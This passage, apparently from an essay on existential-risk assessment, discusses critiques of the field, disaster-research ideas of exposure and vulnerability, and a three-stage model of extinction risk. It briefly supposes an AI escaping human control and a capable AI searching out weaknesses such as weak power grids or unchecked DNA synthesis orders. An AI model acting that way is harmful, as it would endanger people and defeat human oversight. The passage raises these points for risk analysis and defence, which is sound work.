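Cremer and Kemp argued that the school's values shaped its seemingly neutral analysis. If an existential catastrophe means the loss of humanity's "potential", somebody has to decide what that potential is. People might disagree, for example, about whether a society that chose to stop developing new technology was a success or a permanent disaster. Cremer and Kemp also criticised vague definitions, arbitrary categories of risk and the neglect of methods from established fields such as disaster research. They worried particularly about dangerous remedies, such as the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom had discussed as a way to stop individuals from using destructive technologies. Cremer later wrote that some colleagues had tried to talk them out of publishing, and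 that they had feared losing funding.

Part of the criticism is true of the 2015 report. The decision not to discount the future was a moral judgement, and the people who made it came mostly from one research community.

A claim can be true even if only a narrow group makes it. An asteroid's orbit is the same whoever calculates it, and a public vote would be a poor way to estimate the chance that an AI will escape human control. Criticism of the group's narrowness has more force where an assessment depends on values, such as how many deaths make a catastrophe or how much present people should sacrifice for future ones. A citizens' assembly could sensibly discuss those questions. For AI in 2015, questions of fact and value were hard to separate, because a probability based on almost no data could depend heavily on the beliefs of whoever estimated it.

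The group has also grown. Sandle writes that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small circle of safety campaigners, and the employees' statement of 2026 has more than a hundred times as many signatories as the 2015 report had authors and Oxford advisers. Still, most of the new participants are specialists, and many work for the companies involved. According to Smith, the Stanford panel concluded in 2026 that AI is reshaping billions of lives while the public has had little say in it. Kemp has kept his position, and in *Goliath's Curse*, his 2025 book on the collapse of societies, he recommends citizens' assemblies and juries as a defence against catastrophe.

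*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), by Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Cedervall Lauta and Matthijs Maas, criticized the lists themselves. It argued that the field paid too much attention to hazards, the events that start a disaster. Disaster researchers also study exposure, which is who or what is in the way, and vulnerability, which is how easily they are harmed. An earthquake that kills few people in a city of strong buildings can kill thousands where buildings are weak. Liu and colleagues thought that humanity could also perish through a combination of dull, individually survivable problems, none of which would appear on a list of spectacular threats.

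This way of thinking is useful for AI because it points to problems that governments can fix without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Pamlin and Armstrong could not describe the steps from the AI of 2015 to a catastrophe, but anyone could have identified weaknesses that a hostile or faulty system might exploit, such as badly protected power grids or companies that sell synthetic DNA without checking the order. Fixing these would also help against human criminals.

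Fixing vulnerabilities works less well against an opponent that can think. Unlike an earthquake, a capable AI could search for whatever weaknesses its defenders had overlooked, so fixing nine out of ten might do very little. Pamlin and Armstrong had also already included some vulnerabilities, under the headings of global system collapse and bad global governance.

Some of the people who wrote the early lists went on to adopt part of the criticism. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg broke the risk of extinction into a product:

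chance that a disaster starts × chance that it then spreads worldwide × chance that it then kills everyone.

If the three numbers were 10%, 20% and 5%, the risk would be 0.1%, and halving any one of them would halve the total. A government that could not prevent a pandemic might still contain it, or make sure some people survived. Pamlin and Armstrong treated a disaster that crossed the infinite threshold as almost certain to end in extinction or permanent collapse, which in effect set the last number for AI close to 100%. If they were right, food stores and shelters would be of little use against AI, and nearly all the protection would have to come earlier.
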